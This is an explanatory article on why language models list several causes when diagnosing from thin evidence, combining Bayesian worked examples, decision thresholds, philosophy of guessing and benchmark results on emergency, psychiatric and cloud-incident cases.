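# Hedging and over-inclusion in language models' diagnoses from little evidence

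## What a diagnosis from little evidence involves

A diagnostic task asks for the cause of something observed, such as an illness, a system failure or an odd laboratory result. Take an online shop whose checkout stops working soon after its engineers release a new version of the software. Customers press the button to pay and get an error message, and nobody has looked any further yet. Five causes would explain the failure, and someone who knows the shop's systems might give them these probabilities:

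- a faulty release, 0.40
- database overload, 0.25
- an expired certificate (the dated file with which a server proves its identity), 0.15
- a network fault, 0.12
- an outage at the payment provider, 0.08

Each candidate cause defines a scenario, a possible state of affairs that would explain the evidence. Because the probabilities add up to 1, they leave no room for a sixth cause or for two causes acting together. Assuming a single cause keeps the arithmetic simple, but Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of advice for engineers who run large computer systems, points out that several factors can jointly bring a system down when none of them would do so alone.

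A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text, often gives several causes at once when asked for a diagnosis from little evidence. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) found in *MedClarify* that models often gave several diagnoses of similar likelihood, especially when the description of the patient was incomplete. Sometimes the evidence supports only such a list, but sometimes it is enough for a much more definite answer.

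Benchmarks in several fields give models such tasks. In emergency medicine, *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 154,834 emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission, each cut off at the moment of admission. In psychiatry, *MentalBench* (2026) contains 24,750 synthetic patient cases, some of which lack the one fact that would separate two disorders. In cloud operations, the work of keeping large online services running, *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 incident reports and keeps only the details known when engineers first reported the trouble. In materials research, *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 problems, each of which describes a real study and asks for an outcome the model has not seen or for the conclusion that selected evidence supports. Many of these problems run from set-up to result instead of from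 symptom to cause, but the difficulty is much the same, because several outcomes look plausible and the study found only some of them.

The evidence in these tests can be very limited. In one of the incidents that Tran and colleagues collected, Gmail delivered email late around the world on 27 April 2022 and rejected some incoming messages. The cause was a configuration change that disrupted Gmail's traffic management, but the symptoms don't identify that cause, since overloaded servers could also delay mail. In the emergency records, laboratory results were available by the cutoff for only 16% of visits. Li and colleagues used a language model to check each recorded diagnosis against the admission record, and it found no way to derive 30.4% of the diagnoses from that record.

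Missing evidence lowers diagnostic accuracy, and some kinds lower it far more than others. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points when Wong and colleagues hid the laboratory results, but by only 7.2 when they hid the symptoms. Many tests leave out cases with missing evidence. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), a study of psychiatric diagnosis, excluded incomplete workups, ambiguous conclusions and patients with more than one disorder when selecting its 712 hospital records. A model's score on those records is poor evidence of how it behaves when much of the evidence is missing.

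### How evidence changes the probabilities

The probability of a cause before a new piece of evidence comes in is its prior. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the cause is the true one. Multiplying the two for every cause, and then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, gives the posterior, which is the probability of the cause once the evidence is in:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all causes)

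Priors usually come from experience with similar cases. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* is one published source, drawn from thousands of the company's outage reviews between 2010 and 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of those outages and configuration changes another 31%, while service provider changes and capacity management problems triggered 5% each. These figures are old and come from a single company, and the probabilities in the checkout example are invented. Still, Google's figures show why an engineer would closely examine a release that went out just before the failure.

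Now suppose the engineer opens the log, the program's record of events, and finds that a secure connection broke off just before the first error. Suppose this entry is three times as likely if the certificate has expired (probability 0.6) as it is under any of the other four causes (0.2 each).

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the log entry | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.31 |
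| Database overload | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.19 |
| Expired certificate | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.35 |
| Network fault | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| Payment provider outage | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.260 | 1.00 |

The certificate moves from third place to first, but it is still more likely than not to be fine, because the other explanations together have a probability of 0.65. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so 0.3 against 0.1 would give the same posteriors.

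The log entry is a mild case of discriminating evidence, which fits one candidate cause and counts against the others. Another complaint from a customer who cannot pay would be about equally likely under all five causes, so it would leave their probabilities essentially unchanged. The certificate's expiry date would discriminate far better. If the date is months away, the certificate's probability drops to zero and the faulty release's, calculated from the original priors, rises to 0.47. Google similarly describes an ideal test as one with mutually exclusive outcomes, so that it rules one group of causes in and another out.

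Good evidence can quickly overturn strong priors. Google describes a customer whose application had slowed almost tenfold. A slowdown like that usually comes from more traffic or a recent change to the system. The engineers could dismiss both, because the only surge in traffic had been brief and the slowdown began days after the last change.

Counting the same evidence twice makes the calculation wrong. If the broken connection left two lines in the log and the engineer treated them as independent findings, the certificate's probability would rise to 0.61 with no new information. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), an answer earns the top mark for updating only if it avoids this mistake and doesn't neglect base rates, which are how common each condition is to begin with.

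### The forms an answer can take

Go back to the moment before anyone opened the log, when the faulty release stood at 0.40. A model asked for the cause could answer in any of these ways:

| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| One cause | The new release broke the checkout. |
| Unranked list | The cause is the release, the database, the certificate or the network. |
| Ranked list | Most likely first: the release, database overload, an expired certificate. |
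| List with probabilities | Release 0.40, database overload 0.25, expired certificate 0.15, network fault 0.12, payment provider outage 0.08. |
| Abstention | The error message alone does not identify the cause. Check the certificate's expiry date and the load on the database first. |

These forms differ in how much information the engineer can recover from them. The unranked list doesn't distinguish a cause with a probability of 0.40 from one with 0.12. Ranking shows which cause is more probable but not by how much, since the same ranking would fit probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. These gaps matter in practice. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that suggests pneumonia, where a clinician may need to act very differently on a probability of 20% than on one of 90%.

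The questioner often chooses the form of a diagnosis. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied failures in cloud systems. They instructed models to return a ranked list of *k* hypotheses, each with a suspected component, a fault type, the path along which the fault spread and a justification. When a model is told to give *k* causes, the length of its list is not evidence of hedging.

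Abstention means declining to name a cause, or asking for more evidence first, and it can be useful or empty. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues, which they have not yet tested in use, gives two points out of five to a generic "please consult a doctor". An answer that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets three, and the top mark can require a sensible next step towards resolving it. The sample abstention in the table would score fairly well on this rubric, but "More information is needed" would not.

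### Hedges, errors and calibration

A list hedge is an answer that names several causes instead of committing to one. A verbal hedge is wording such as "possibly" or "may be" that weakens a claim without adding causes. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. "The cause is the release, the database, the certificate or the network" names four causes without expressing doubt, while "It might possibly be the release, though it is hard to be sure" expresses doubt but names only one. A search for "may" and "possibly" would miss the first answer, which gives the engineer three extra causes to check.

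Over-inclusion means naming causes that the available evidence does not support well enough to justify including them. How much support is enough depends partly on the harm of missing a cause and the burden of checking for it. Whether a cause is over-included depends on the evidence the model has when it answers, not on which cause turns out to be correct. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that a rater should judge a list of possible diagnoses by what was known at the time, and should not mark it down merely because the diagnosis confirmed later was not at the top.

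In the psychiatric cases in *MentalBench*, whether a model should name one disorder or two depends on whether the case includes one deciding fact. For example, to tell schizoaffective disorder from major depression, a psychiatrist needs to know whether psychotic symptoms persisted independently for at least two weeks. *MentalBench* leaves out the deciding fact in 6,525 cases, where the correct answer is both disorders, and includes it in another 13,050, where only one diagnosis is correct. A model that always names both disorders is over-inclusive only in the second group.

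Conversely, a model can name the true cause without grounds for it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Lyu (2026) had models investigate simulated cloud failures step by step. GPT-5 identified the right root cause but had not gathered the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another.

A confident error is a wrong cause stated without any sign of doubt. For example, "The new release broke the checkout" is a confident error if the actual cause was an expired certificate. Someone who gave that answer after every failure of this kind would name the most probable cause each time and still make a confident error in six cases out of ten.

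Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. The 0.40 for a faulty release is well calibrated if about 40 in 100 claims given that probability prove correct. One failed checkout is not enough to judge this, and Jiang and colleagues insist that measuring calibration requires predictions and outcomes from a set of cases. Gao and colleagues asked two models for the probability of three conditions in 660 hospital patients. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was 0.59 for one model and 0.77 for the other. For a conventional statistical classifier trained on the same records, the gap was at most 0.10. The models were Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, both far behind current ones, so the results show how large a calibration error can be but are weak evidence about models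 in use today.

### Precision, recall and F1

An evaluator scores a model's answer against a reference answer, which is the cause or set of causes counted as correct. Precision is the share of the causes named by the model that are in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the causes in the reference answer that the model named. Li and colleagues use both measures to score lists of diagnoses.

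Suppose the certificate had in fact expired, and the model gave the unranked list of release, database, certificate and network. One of its four causes is in the reference answer, so precision is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The reference contains one cause and the model named it, so recall is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4

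The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, whereas an ordinary average would have given this list 0.625. When a list of *n* causes includes the single true one, the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (*n* + 1). The score is 1 for the true cause alone, 0.67 for a list of two and 0.33 for all five candidates. Under a hit-in-list rule, all three would get full credit because each includes the true cause. The choice of rule matters a good deal when the alternative to a longer list is a wrong answer.

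Precision and recall ignore order and stated probabilities, so the four-cause list would score 0.4 even if the model had put the certificate first at 0.90. Low precision also doesn't prove over-inclusion. The reference in the emergency test consists of diagnoses coded for billing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so it omits conditions that a doctor reasonably suspected at admission and later ruled out. A model that names such a condition loses precision even though the doctor suspected it too.

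## When listing several causes is justified

Listing several causes is justified when each one is worth naming, given its probability and what the reader stands to gain or lose.

### The inclusion threshold

Suppose that naming a true cause gains the reader B and naming a false one costs C. For the checkout, B might be the sales that the shop saves because an engineer looks in the right place sooner, and C the time an engineer wastes on a part that works. If cause *i* has probability pᵢ, the expected gain from naming it is

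pᵢ × B − (1 − pᵢ) × C

Leaving the cause out gains nothing and costs nothing, so naming it pays when this expression is above zero. Rearranged, that gives the inclusion threshold:

name cause *i* when pᵢ > C ÷ (B + C)

With B = 4C, for example, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Counting in units of C, the faulty release then has an expected gain of 0.40 × 4 − 0.60 = 1.00 and the database overload one of 0.25. The expired certificate comes out at −0.25, so naming it would do more harm than good on average. Other ratios give other lists:

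| Gain from a true cause | Threshold | Causes to name |
|---|---|---|
| B = C | 0.5 | None |
| B = 4C | 0.2 | Release, database |
| B = 9C | 0.1 | Release, database, certificate, network |

A list of four causes is therefore right for one reader and over-inclusive for another with the same evidence. When B equals C, the model should abstain, because even the most probable cause, the release, has a less than even chance of being correct.

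Only the ratio of B to C matters, so higher stakes don't always call for more certainty. Kyburg gives an example in *Full Belief*. A new antibiotic has a 0.8 probability of being non-toxic in pigs, and the same probability in humans. Pigs usually recover from the disease it treats, while humans almost always die of it. Far more is at stake with sick children than with sick pigs, but the children also have far more to gain, so it makes sense to give the drug to them and not to the pigs.

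Doctors have used the same algebra since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write their answer as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the inclusion threshold with H in place of C. They also add a weight for the patient's values, so that someone who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold to other decisions, including whether to tell a patient about an untreatable disease, which is much closer than treatment is to what a model does when it answers.

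The derivation assumes that gains and losses add up, so each false cause subtracts C regardless of what else is on the list. This fits a shop that calls out a separate team for every cause named. It fits less well when a single engineer works down a ranked list and stops when she finds the fault. She checks the certificate only after ruling out the release and the database, which raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.15 ÷ 0.35 = 0.43. At B = 4C, the certificate now passes the threshold, and the remaining two causes pass when their turn comes. A ranked list can therefore reasonably be longer than an unranked one, as long as a late discovery is worth nearly as much as an early one.

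*Set-valued classification (2021)*, an overview of methods that give several labels in one answer, finds that the best set takes one of three forms, depending on the goal. One includes every label above a probability threshold, and another includes the *k* most probable labels, where *k* can vary from case to case. The threshold is the natural choice here because it follows directly from what the reader gains and loses.

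### Accuracy against informativeness

Philosophers have reached similar rules without considering sales or wasted time. They start from two conflicting aims, that an answer should be true and that it should be informative, meaning that it excludes possibilities. In the checkout case, "one of the five causes" is certain to be true but excludes nothing, while "the release" excludes four causes but has a probability of only 0.40.

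Isaac Levi worked out this trade in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). As Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the theory, the best answer is the one that maximises

probability of the answer − q × M

Here M measures how much the answer leaves open. If every possibility counts equally, M is the share of possibilities that the answer allows. The number q, from 0 to 1, is the inquirer's boldness. In Olsson's example, a liquid will turn red, white or blue, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At q = 0.3, "red" scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and "red or white" scores 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the inquirer should commit to red. At q = 0.2, the scores are 0.83 and 0.86, so the inquirer should give the more cautious answer, "red or white".

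Adding a possibility to the answer raises M by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possibilities, so Levi's rule amounts to naming each cause whose probability exceeds q/*n*. With the five checkout causes, q = 1 gives a threshold of 0.2 and q = 0.5 gives 0.1, the same thresholds as B = 4C and B = 9C. But q cannot exceed 1, so Levi's threshold never rises above 0.2 here, and his rule has no counterpart to B = C. This is because he treats suspending judgment differently. For Levi, an inquirer who cannot decide accepts only that one of the five causes is at work, which takes no effort, whereas an engineer who receives the same five names as an answer has five things to check.

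Olsson doubts that a list counts as an answer. Someone who asks what colour a liquid will be doesn't stop asking on hearing "red or white". Olsson suggests that such a reply answers the more modest question "What is the strongest conclusion the evidence allows?" Levi replies that doubt comes in degrees, and that an inquirer should be free to suspend judgment between two candidates without suspending it between all of them. Both points seem right for diagnosis. "The release or the database" can be the best conclusion from the evidence so far, but it leaves the investigation open.

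In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) build a related theory from the guesses people find natural. In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Going by past applicants, the probabilities are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a sensible guess about where he will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale or Stanford" is a strange guess because it skips Harvard, which is likelier than Stanford. Under a rule they call Filtering, a guess that includes one possibility must also include every more probable one.

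They score a guess by multiplying its probability by J raised to the share of possibilities it excludes:

expected value = P × J^(share excluded)

A false guess is worth nothing. J is at least 1, and it is higher for a guesser who cares more about being informative. For the checkout, the most probable answers of each length score as follows:

| Causes named | Probability | Share excluded | Value at J = 4 | Value at J = 20 |
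|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.21 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 1.49 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So at J = 4 the best answer names the release and the database, and at J = 20 it names the release alone. The change happens at about J = 11.3. Longer lists do better as J gets lower, and below about 1.5 the best answer lists all five causes. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that for any question, every length of list, from one answer to all of them, is best at some value of J.

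Skipper shows in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* that the formula's best guess can change when someone merely divides the unlikely possibilities more finely. If we split the payment provider outage, at 0.08, into four kinds of outage at 0.02 each, there are eight possibilities, and at J = 20 the best answer changes from the release alone to the release or the database, though nobody has learned anything about either. Levi's threshold also changes, because q/*n* falls as *n* grows. Skipper repairs the formula by measuring specificity with a logarithm, so that a comparison between two guesses no longer depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities that both exclude. The threshold based on B and C doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the number of possibilities.

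J also does not replace B and C. Dorst and Mandelkern describe a person who will be punched unless he guesses the exact number of jellybeans in a jar. He should name a number, even if he has very little idea. They take this to tell us about the act of speaking, while J describes what someone privately considers the best answer. A model's diagnosis is an act with consequences for its reader, so those consequences should decide how long the list is. The philosophical accounts, especially Filtering, are more useful for understanding what a list should contain.

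They also suggest some caution about where to end a list. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a box with five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one green, and calls "red or blue" a strange guess, since yellow is just as likely as blue. The certificate and the network fault are almost equally likely, at 0.15 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.13 would separate them, but an engineer's estimates are rarely precise enough to support that, so naming both or neither is easier to defend.

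### Hard cases

An improbable illness can belong on the list if it is deadly. Suppose a patient has a 0.03 probability of such an illness, and catching it does 99 times as much good as a needless test does harm. The threshold for listing it is then 0.01, so it belongs on the list. A mild illness with a probability of 0.15 may not, if its threshold is 0.2. Listing only the deadly illness breaks Filtering, but this is justified because Filtering assumes that every correct answer is worth the same. Li and colleagues found a clinician doing something similar in the emergency records, including a few dangerous conditions more readily but not every condition.

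Whether to list a cause also depends on what will be done about it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A possible cancer can therefore belong on a list of conditions to test for at a probability far too low to justify treating it. An answer is hard to judge unless it makes clear whether it is listing causes to test for or causes to treat. Severity does not justify adding an improbable cause that would do little harm if missed.

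When two causes operate together, naming both is correct. Suppose the new release sends the database far more queries than the old one, and an engineer puts the probability that the release contributed at 0.8 and that overload contributed at 0.7. The two figures add up to more than 1 because both causes can contribute at once. The threshold still works because it is derived for each cause separately, and both causes pass it even when B equals C. The formulas of Levi and of Dorst and Mandelkern apply only to mutually exclusive possibilities, so each combination of causes has to count as a separate possibility. Five causes form 31 combinations, and "the release and the overload together" is exactly one of them. That makes it a highly specific claim, whereas "the release or the overload" is a list hedge, and a bare list of the two names could mean either.

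In hospitals, where patients often have several illnesses at once, the value of correct diagnoses and the penalty for incorrect ones may also need to be handled differently. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that captures as much value as it can, for instance by including severe diseases, while limiting the penalty for incorrect predictions. A hospital using this method must decide how much error to tolerate, but not how many false diagnoses one true diagnosis is worth.

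A single broad category can stand for several causes. "A fault in the shop's own systems" covers the release, the database and the certificate. Its probability is 0.80, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 that none of the three passes alone. It looks like a single committed answer, but it rules out no more than a list of the three would. The category is enough if the engineers can switch to a backup that runs the old release with its own database and certificate. Otherwise they still have to check three things that the answer doesn't name.

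The same reasoning applies to causes that look like single items. "A faulty release" could be a bug in the payment form, a wrong setting or a missing file, and with enough subdivision each of these would fall below any threshold. But if restoring the previous version fixes all of them, the release is the right level of detail for the first response. A category also needs more than high probability to be justified. "Something other than the release" has a probability of 0.60 but gives the engineers almost nothing to act on. It is still the better answer if someone asks whether the release is to blame, even though the release is the best single answer if they ask which cause it was. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry (2024)* treats this clash as an unsolved problem, because answers to related questions should be consistent. In practice, an evaluator should judge a model's answer against the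 question the model was asked.

Finally, the evidence may be too thin to rule out any cause. Suppose each of the five checkout causes has a probability of 0.20. All five would deserve a place if B = 9C, none would if B = C, and each would sit exactly on the threshold if B = 4C, so no ratio favours naming some and leaving out others. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula does worse here, since at J = 4 its best answer is any four of the five. Skipper raises this problem with a fair die, where the best answer at J = 4 is also four faces, and argues that some neutral setting ought to make all guesses equally good when nothing favours any face. A partial list would also mislead the engineers, who would assume that the model had a reason for leaving out the fifth cause. The model can honestly either abstain or say that all five remain open, preferably with a check that would distinguish them.

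### Judging a list when the costs are unknown

One objection is that calling a list over-inclusive seems to have no definite meaning if the right length depends on B and C and the evaluator doesn't know them. A list of four causes is the right length at B = 9C but two causes too long at B = 4C. The evaluator can't easily look up B and C either. Medical researchers have repeatedly tried to measure treatment thresholds, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best method. The threshold varies with the disease, how ill the patient is, and the weight that individual doctors and patients give to risks and benefits.

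The objection is largely correct when an evaluator judges a single list by its length. But even without knowing the stakes, an evaluator can learn a good deal from how the list changes when the evidence changes.

One test is whether a list shrinks when the model gets evidence that strongly favors one cause. The evaluator gives the model the same case with and without the evidence, for the same reader, so that B and C don't change. Suppose the engineer discovers that the certificate expired just before the first error, and this finding is 60 times as likely if the certificate caused the failure as under any of the other causes. The certificate's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.91, and the release's falls from 0.40 to 0.04. Readers with B = 4C and B = 9C started with lists of two and four causes, but both should now get only the certificate. Only a reader with B of at least 24C would still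 want the release listed. A model that repeats its original four causes is over-including for almost every reader. *MentalBench* allows this comparison because it has cases with and without a deciding fact.

This test works only if the evidence strongly favours one cause over all the others. Evidence that just rules out one cause makes the others more probable and may add a new one to the list. With a threshold of 0.14, the original list is the release, the database and the certificate. If the certificate turns out to be valid for months, the network fault rises from 0.12 to just over 0.14 and replaces it. The list still has three causes, as it should. The weaker log entry considered earlier, which raised the certificate only to 0.35, would also leave two causes on the list for a reader whose threshold is 0.2, though not the same two as before.

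The other test, which can be applied to a single answer, is whether the list names causes that the evidence has ruled out. If a cause has a probability of zero, the expected gain from naming it is −C, however large B is. If the engineer has confirmed that the certificate is valid, an answer that still lists it as a possible cause is over-inclusive for every reader who loses anything by following a false lead.

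Real evidence rarely reduces a probability to zero, since the engineer may have looked at the wrong server. Kyburg points out that if nobody ever risks more than 99 units to gain one, a probability above 0.99 leads to the same decisions as certainty. By the same reasoning, if no reader values a true cause at more than 99 times the harm of a false one, no cause with a probability below 0.01 belongs in the answer. The evaluator then needs only an upper limit on the ratio of B to C, which is much easier to agree on than the exact ratio. The limit may have to be higher for a few deadly illnesses.

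A list can pass both tests and still be too long for its reader. The four-cause answer to the original checkout failure includes no cause that the evidence has ruled out, and it may shrink as it should once the certificate's expiry date is known. Whether the third and fourth causes belonged on the list depends only on how the burden of including them compares with the harm of leaving them out.

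## How much models over-list in tests

Researchers have measured over-listing mainly on medical cases. Some compare a model's diagnoses with those a hospital recorded for the same patient. These cases are realistic, but the recorded diagnoses are an incomplete reference answer. Other researchers write cases in which the evidence rules out all but one diagnosis, and check whether the model still names a second. These cases have a clear correct answer but may not resemble real patients. Models over-list in both kinds of test, but by very different amounts.

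### More diagnoses than the hospital recorded

For each emergency visit, Li and colleagues gave the models a text version of the record up to admission. It contained the patient's complaint, vital signs, medicines and earlier illnesses, plus any test results that had arrived. An electrocardiogram was available for 74% of visits and a radiology report for 65%. The prompt asked for the visit's diagnoses without saying how many to give, but its sample answer had room for two.

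The reference answer came from the diagnoses the hospital billed for the visit. A language model checked these against the admission record and found direct evidence for 32.7% of them and only indirect evidence, such as a previous illness or a medicine the patient took at home, for another 37.0%. The main scores count only diagnoses with direct evidence. A second language model decided whether two differently worded diagnoses meant the same condition, and its count of matches agreed with a manual check in 94 of 100 sampled answers.

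The hospital had recorded about 1.4 diagnoses per visit, excluding unsupported ones. Models with no training on these records named between 1.76 and 6.0 on average. The table gives results for the two strongest general models, with and without a few examples, for a small model that Li and colleagues trained on the task, and for a clinician.

| System | Diagnoses per visit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
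|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.78 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with examples | 2.76 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.43 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 2.21 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Clinician | 2.58 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Claude Opus 4.8 found more of the recorded diagnoses than any other system, but about five in six of the names it listed matched no recorded diagnosis. It averaged 5.78 names per visit, compared with 1.43 recorded diagnoses, so even a list containing every recorded diagnosis would have a precision of only 0.25. GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Claude's recall with far fewer names.

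The other models did no better. GLM-5.2 had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.69, and Nemotron-550B had 0.16 and 0.54. Three small medical models (MedGemma-4B, OpenBioLLM-8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B) had precision between 0.10 and 0.26 and recall no higher than 0.53. The models tested were recent in mid-2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

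### What the extra names were worth

Li and colleagues tested whether the models over-listed because they didn't know that short answers were expected. They showed GPT-5.5 and Claude five worked examples, each with a short list of diagnoses that the evidence supported. GPT-5.5's lists shrank by about a third and Claude's by more than half. Claude's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.40, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 0.40. GPT-5.5's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.59 and its precision rose only from 0.27 to 0.30, but F1 depends mostly on the lower of the two, so the small gain in precision offset the large loss in recall.

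Comparing the two runs gives a rough estimate of how often the extra names were right. Without examples, Claude named 5.78 diagnoses per visit at a precision of 0.17, or about 0.98 matches. With examples, it named 2.76 at 0.28, or about 0.77 matches. The roughly three extra names therefore added 0.21 matches, or 0.07 per name. By the inclusion threshold, names with a probability of 0.07 are worth giving only to a reader whom a true diagnosis helps at least 13 times as much as a false one harms. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives about 0.22 per extra name, which is enough for a reader with B = 4C.

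These estimates depend on an incomplete reference, but the difference between the two models is still clear. Most of the diagnoses Claude added to its shorter lists were improbable, while GPT-5.5's additions were about as likely to be right as the database overload in the checkout example.

Li and colleagues also cut each list down to its first one or two diagnoses. They report that no general or medical model came close to the trained Qwen model even then, and conclude that the trained model's advantage is more than brevity. That comparison scored the lists against all supported diagnoses, including those with only indirect evidence. The advantage was less clear when they counted only diagnoses with direct evidence. With one diagnosis each, GLM-5.2 and the trained model both had a recall of 0.51, so trimming removed the difference between them.

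In the same analysis, going from one diagnosis to five raised the recall of the frontier models by only 0.16 to 0.20, to 0.81 for Claude and 0.77 for GPT-5.5. Their first diagnosis alone must therefore have had a recall of about 0.6, so most of the diagnoses they recovered were already at the top of the list. This contradicts Li and colleagues, who take the increase as a sign that the models' correct answers lie mostly in later positions.

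Much shorter lists are possible. The trained model, which learned from 113,814 visits, named about 1.2 diagnoses on average and had nearly three times Claude's precision. Trained models reproduced the recorded set exactly in 32% to 36% of visits, while every other model did so in less than 4%. Part of this success may come from learning what this hospital tends to record, but recording habits explain little by themselves, since copying the diagnoses of the most similar patient in the training data gave an F1 of only 0.13. When the model received only the patient's complaint and demographic details, its F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.34, which suggests that it also used the rest of the evidence.

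The price was recall. The trained model missed nearly half of the diagnoses that had direct evidence, whereas Claude missed about one in six.

### The clinician's lists

Li and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to calling any of this over-inclusion. They asked an experienced clinician to diagnose 1,000 randomly chosen visits from the same records, and the clinician also listed more diagnoses than the hospital had recorded, averaging 2.58 per visit with a precision of 0.20. Such a low score from an expert may mean that the reference answers are at fault.

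There are good reasons to think that the evaluation itself partly explains the difference in list length. Billing records omit conditions that a doctor reasonably suspected and later ruled out. The written record also leaves out much of what helps narrow a diagnosis at the bedside, such as how ill the patient looks and how hard they are breathing, so someone working from the text alone should keep more possibilities open. Li and colleagues therefore describe the difference as a property of the evaluation, and don't claim that longer lists are medically unjustified.

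Given this objection, we can't count every name beyond the recorded 1.4 as an error. There is also little evidence that GPT-5.5 over-listed. Its lists were about a third longer than the clinician's, but its precision and recall were both higher. The comparison is approximate because the clinician's scores come from a smaller sample, but it gives no sign that GPT-5.5 was less selective than an expert reading the same text.

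Claude Opus 4.8 named more than twice as many diagnoses as the clinician, although both lacked bedside information and were compared with the same billing records. Those limitations can explain why a careful reader of the record would list 2.58 diagnoses instead of 1.4, but not why a model would list 5.78. A shortage of evidence also doesn't explain why five examples cut Claude's lists by half, since the examples contained no information about the patient. At least some of the length came from a tendency that an instruction could change.

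Li and colleagues also tested two narrower explanations. One was that the models lost precision by naming conditions that were on the hospital's list but supported only by indirect evidence. Leaving those conditions out of the calculation raised Claude's precision by only 0.004, because most of its extra diagnoses were not on the list. This doesn't answer the main objection, since a reasonable suspicion that a doctor later ruled out would also be missing from the list.

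Claude's low score could also have come from the language model that audited the diagnoses misjudging the evidence. Four experts repeated the audit on 1,000 visits, and at least three of them agreed with the model in 76% of cases. When only the diagnoses confirmed by the experts were used for scoring, the ranking of the models stayed the same and Claude's F1 on those visits rose from 0.22 to 0.25, so the auditor's errors explain little of the low score.

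One clinician is weak evidence of normal practice, since a panel of doctors might list two diagnoses or four. The best way to measure over-listing would be to have doctors rate whether each extra diagnosis was reasonable, given what the record contained at the time.

### Dangerous conditions

Long lists are easiest to defend when a missed diagnosis could kill the patient. Li and colleagues therefore rescored the same answers on six conditions that need urgent treatment: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding inside the skull, a blood clot in the lung, stroke and gastrointestinal bleeding.

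| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 78% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 25–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 25–28% |
| Nemotron-550B | 70% | 25–28% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 54% | 78% |

The clinician was much more precise on dangerous conditions than on diagnoses overall, but still named them about 1.8 times as often as the hospital recorded them. GPT-5.5 and Nemotron-550B named dangerous conditions too freely and in the wrong patients, finding fewer of them than the clinician did and raising more false alarms. Gaps in the reference can't explain why the models did worse on both measures, because the clinician was scored against the same reference.

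Claude is harder to judge because it did find more patients with the conditions. In a random sample of 200 visits, it named at least one of the six conditions in 46, while the hospital had recorded one in 14. At 85% recall, about 12 of Claude's alerts were right and 34 were false. At the clinician's rates, the same 14 patients would have led to about 25 alerts, of which 11 were right and 14 false. Claude therefore caught about one more patient for every 20 additional false alarms. A reader who would accept at most 10 false alarms to catch one more patient would call this over-inclusion, while a reader who would accept 50 would call it good practice. With so few patients, the true number of false alarms per extra patient caught could easily be half or twice as large.

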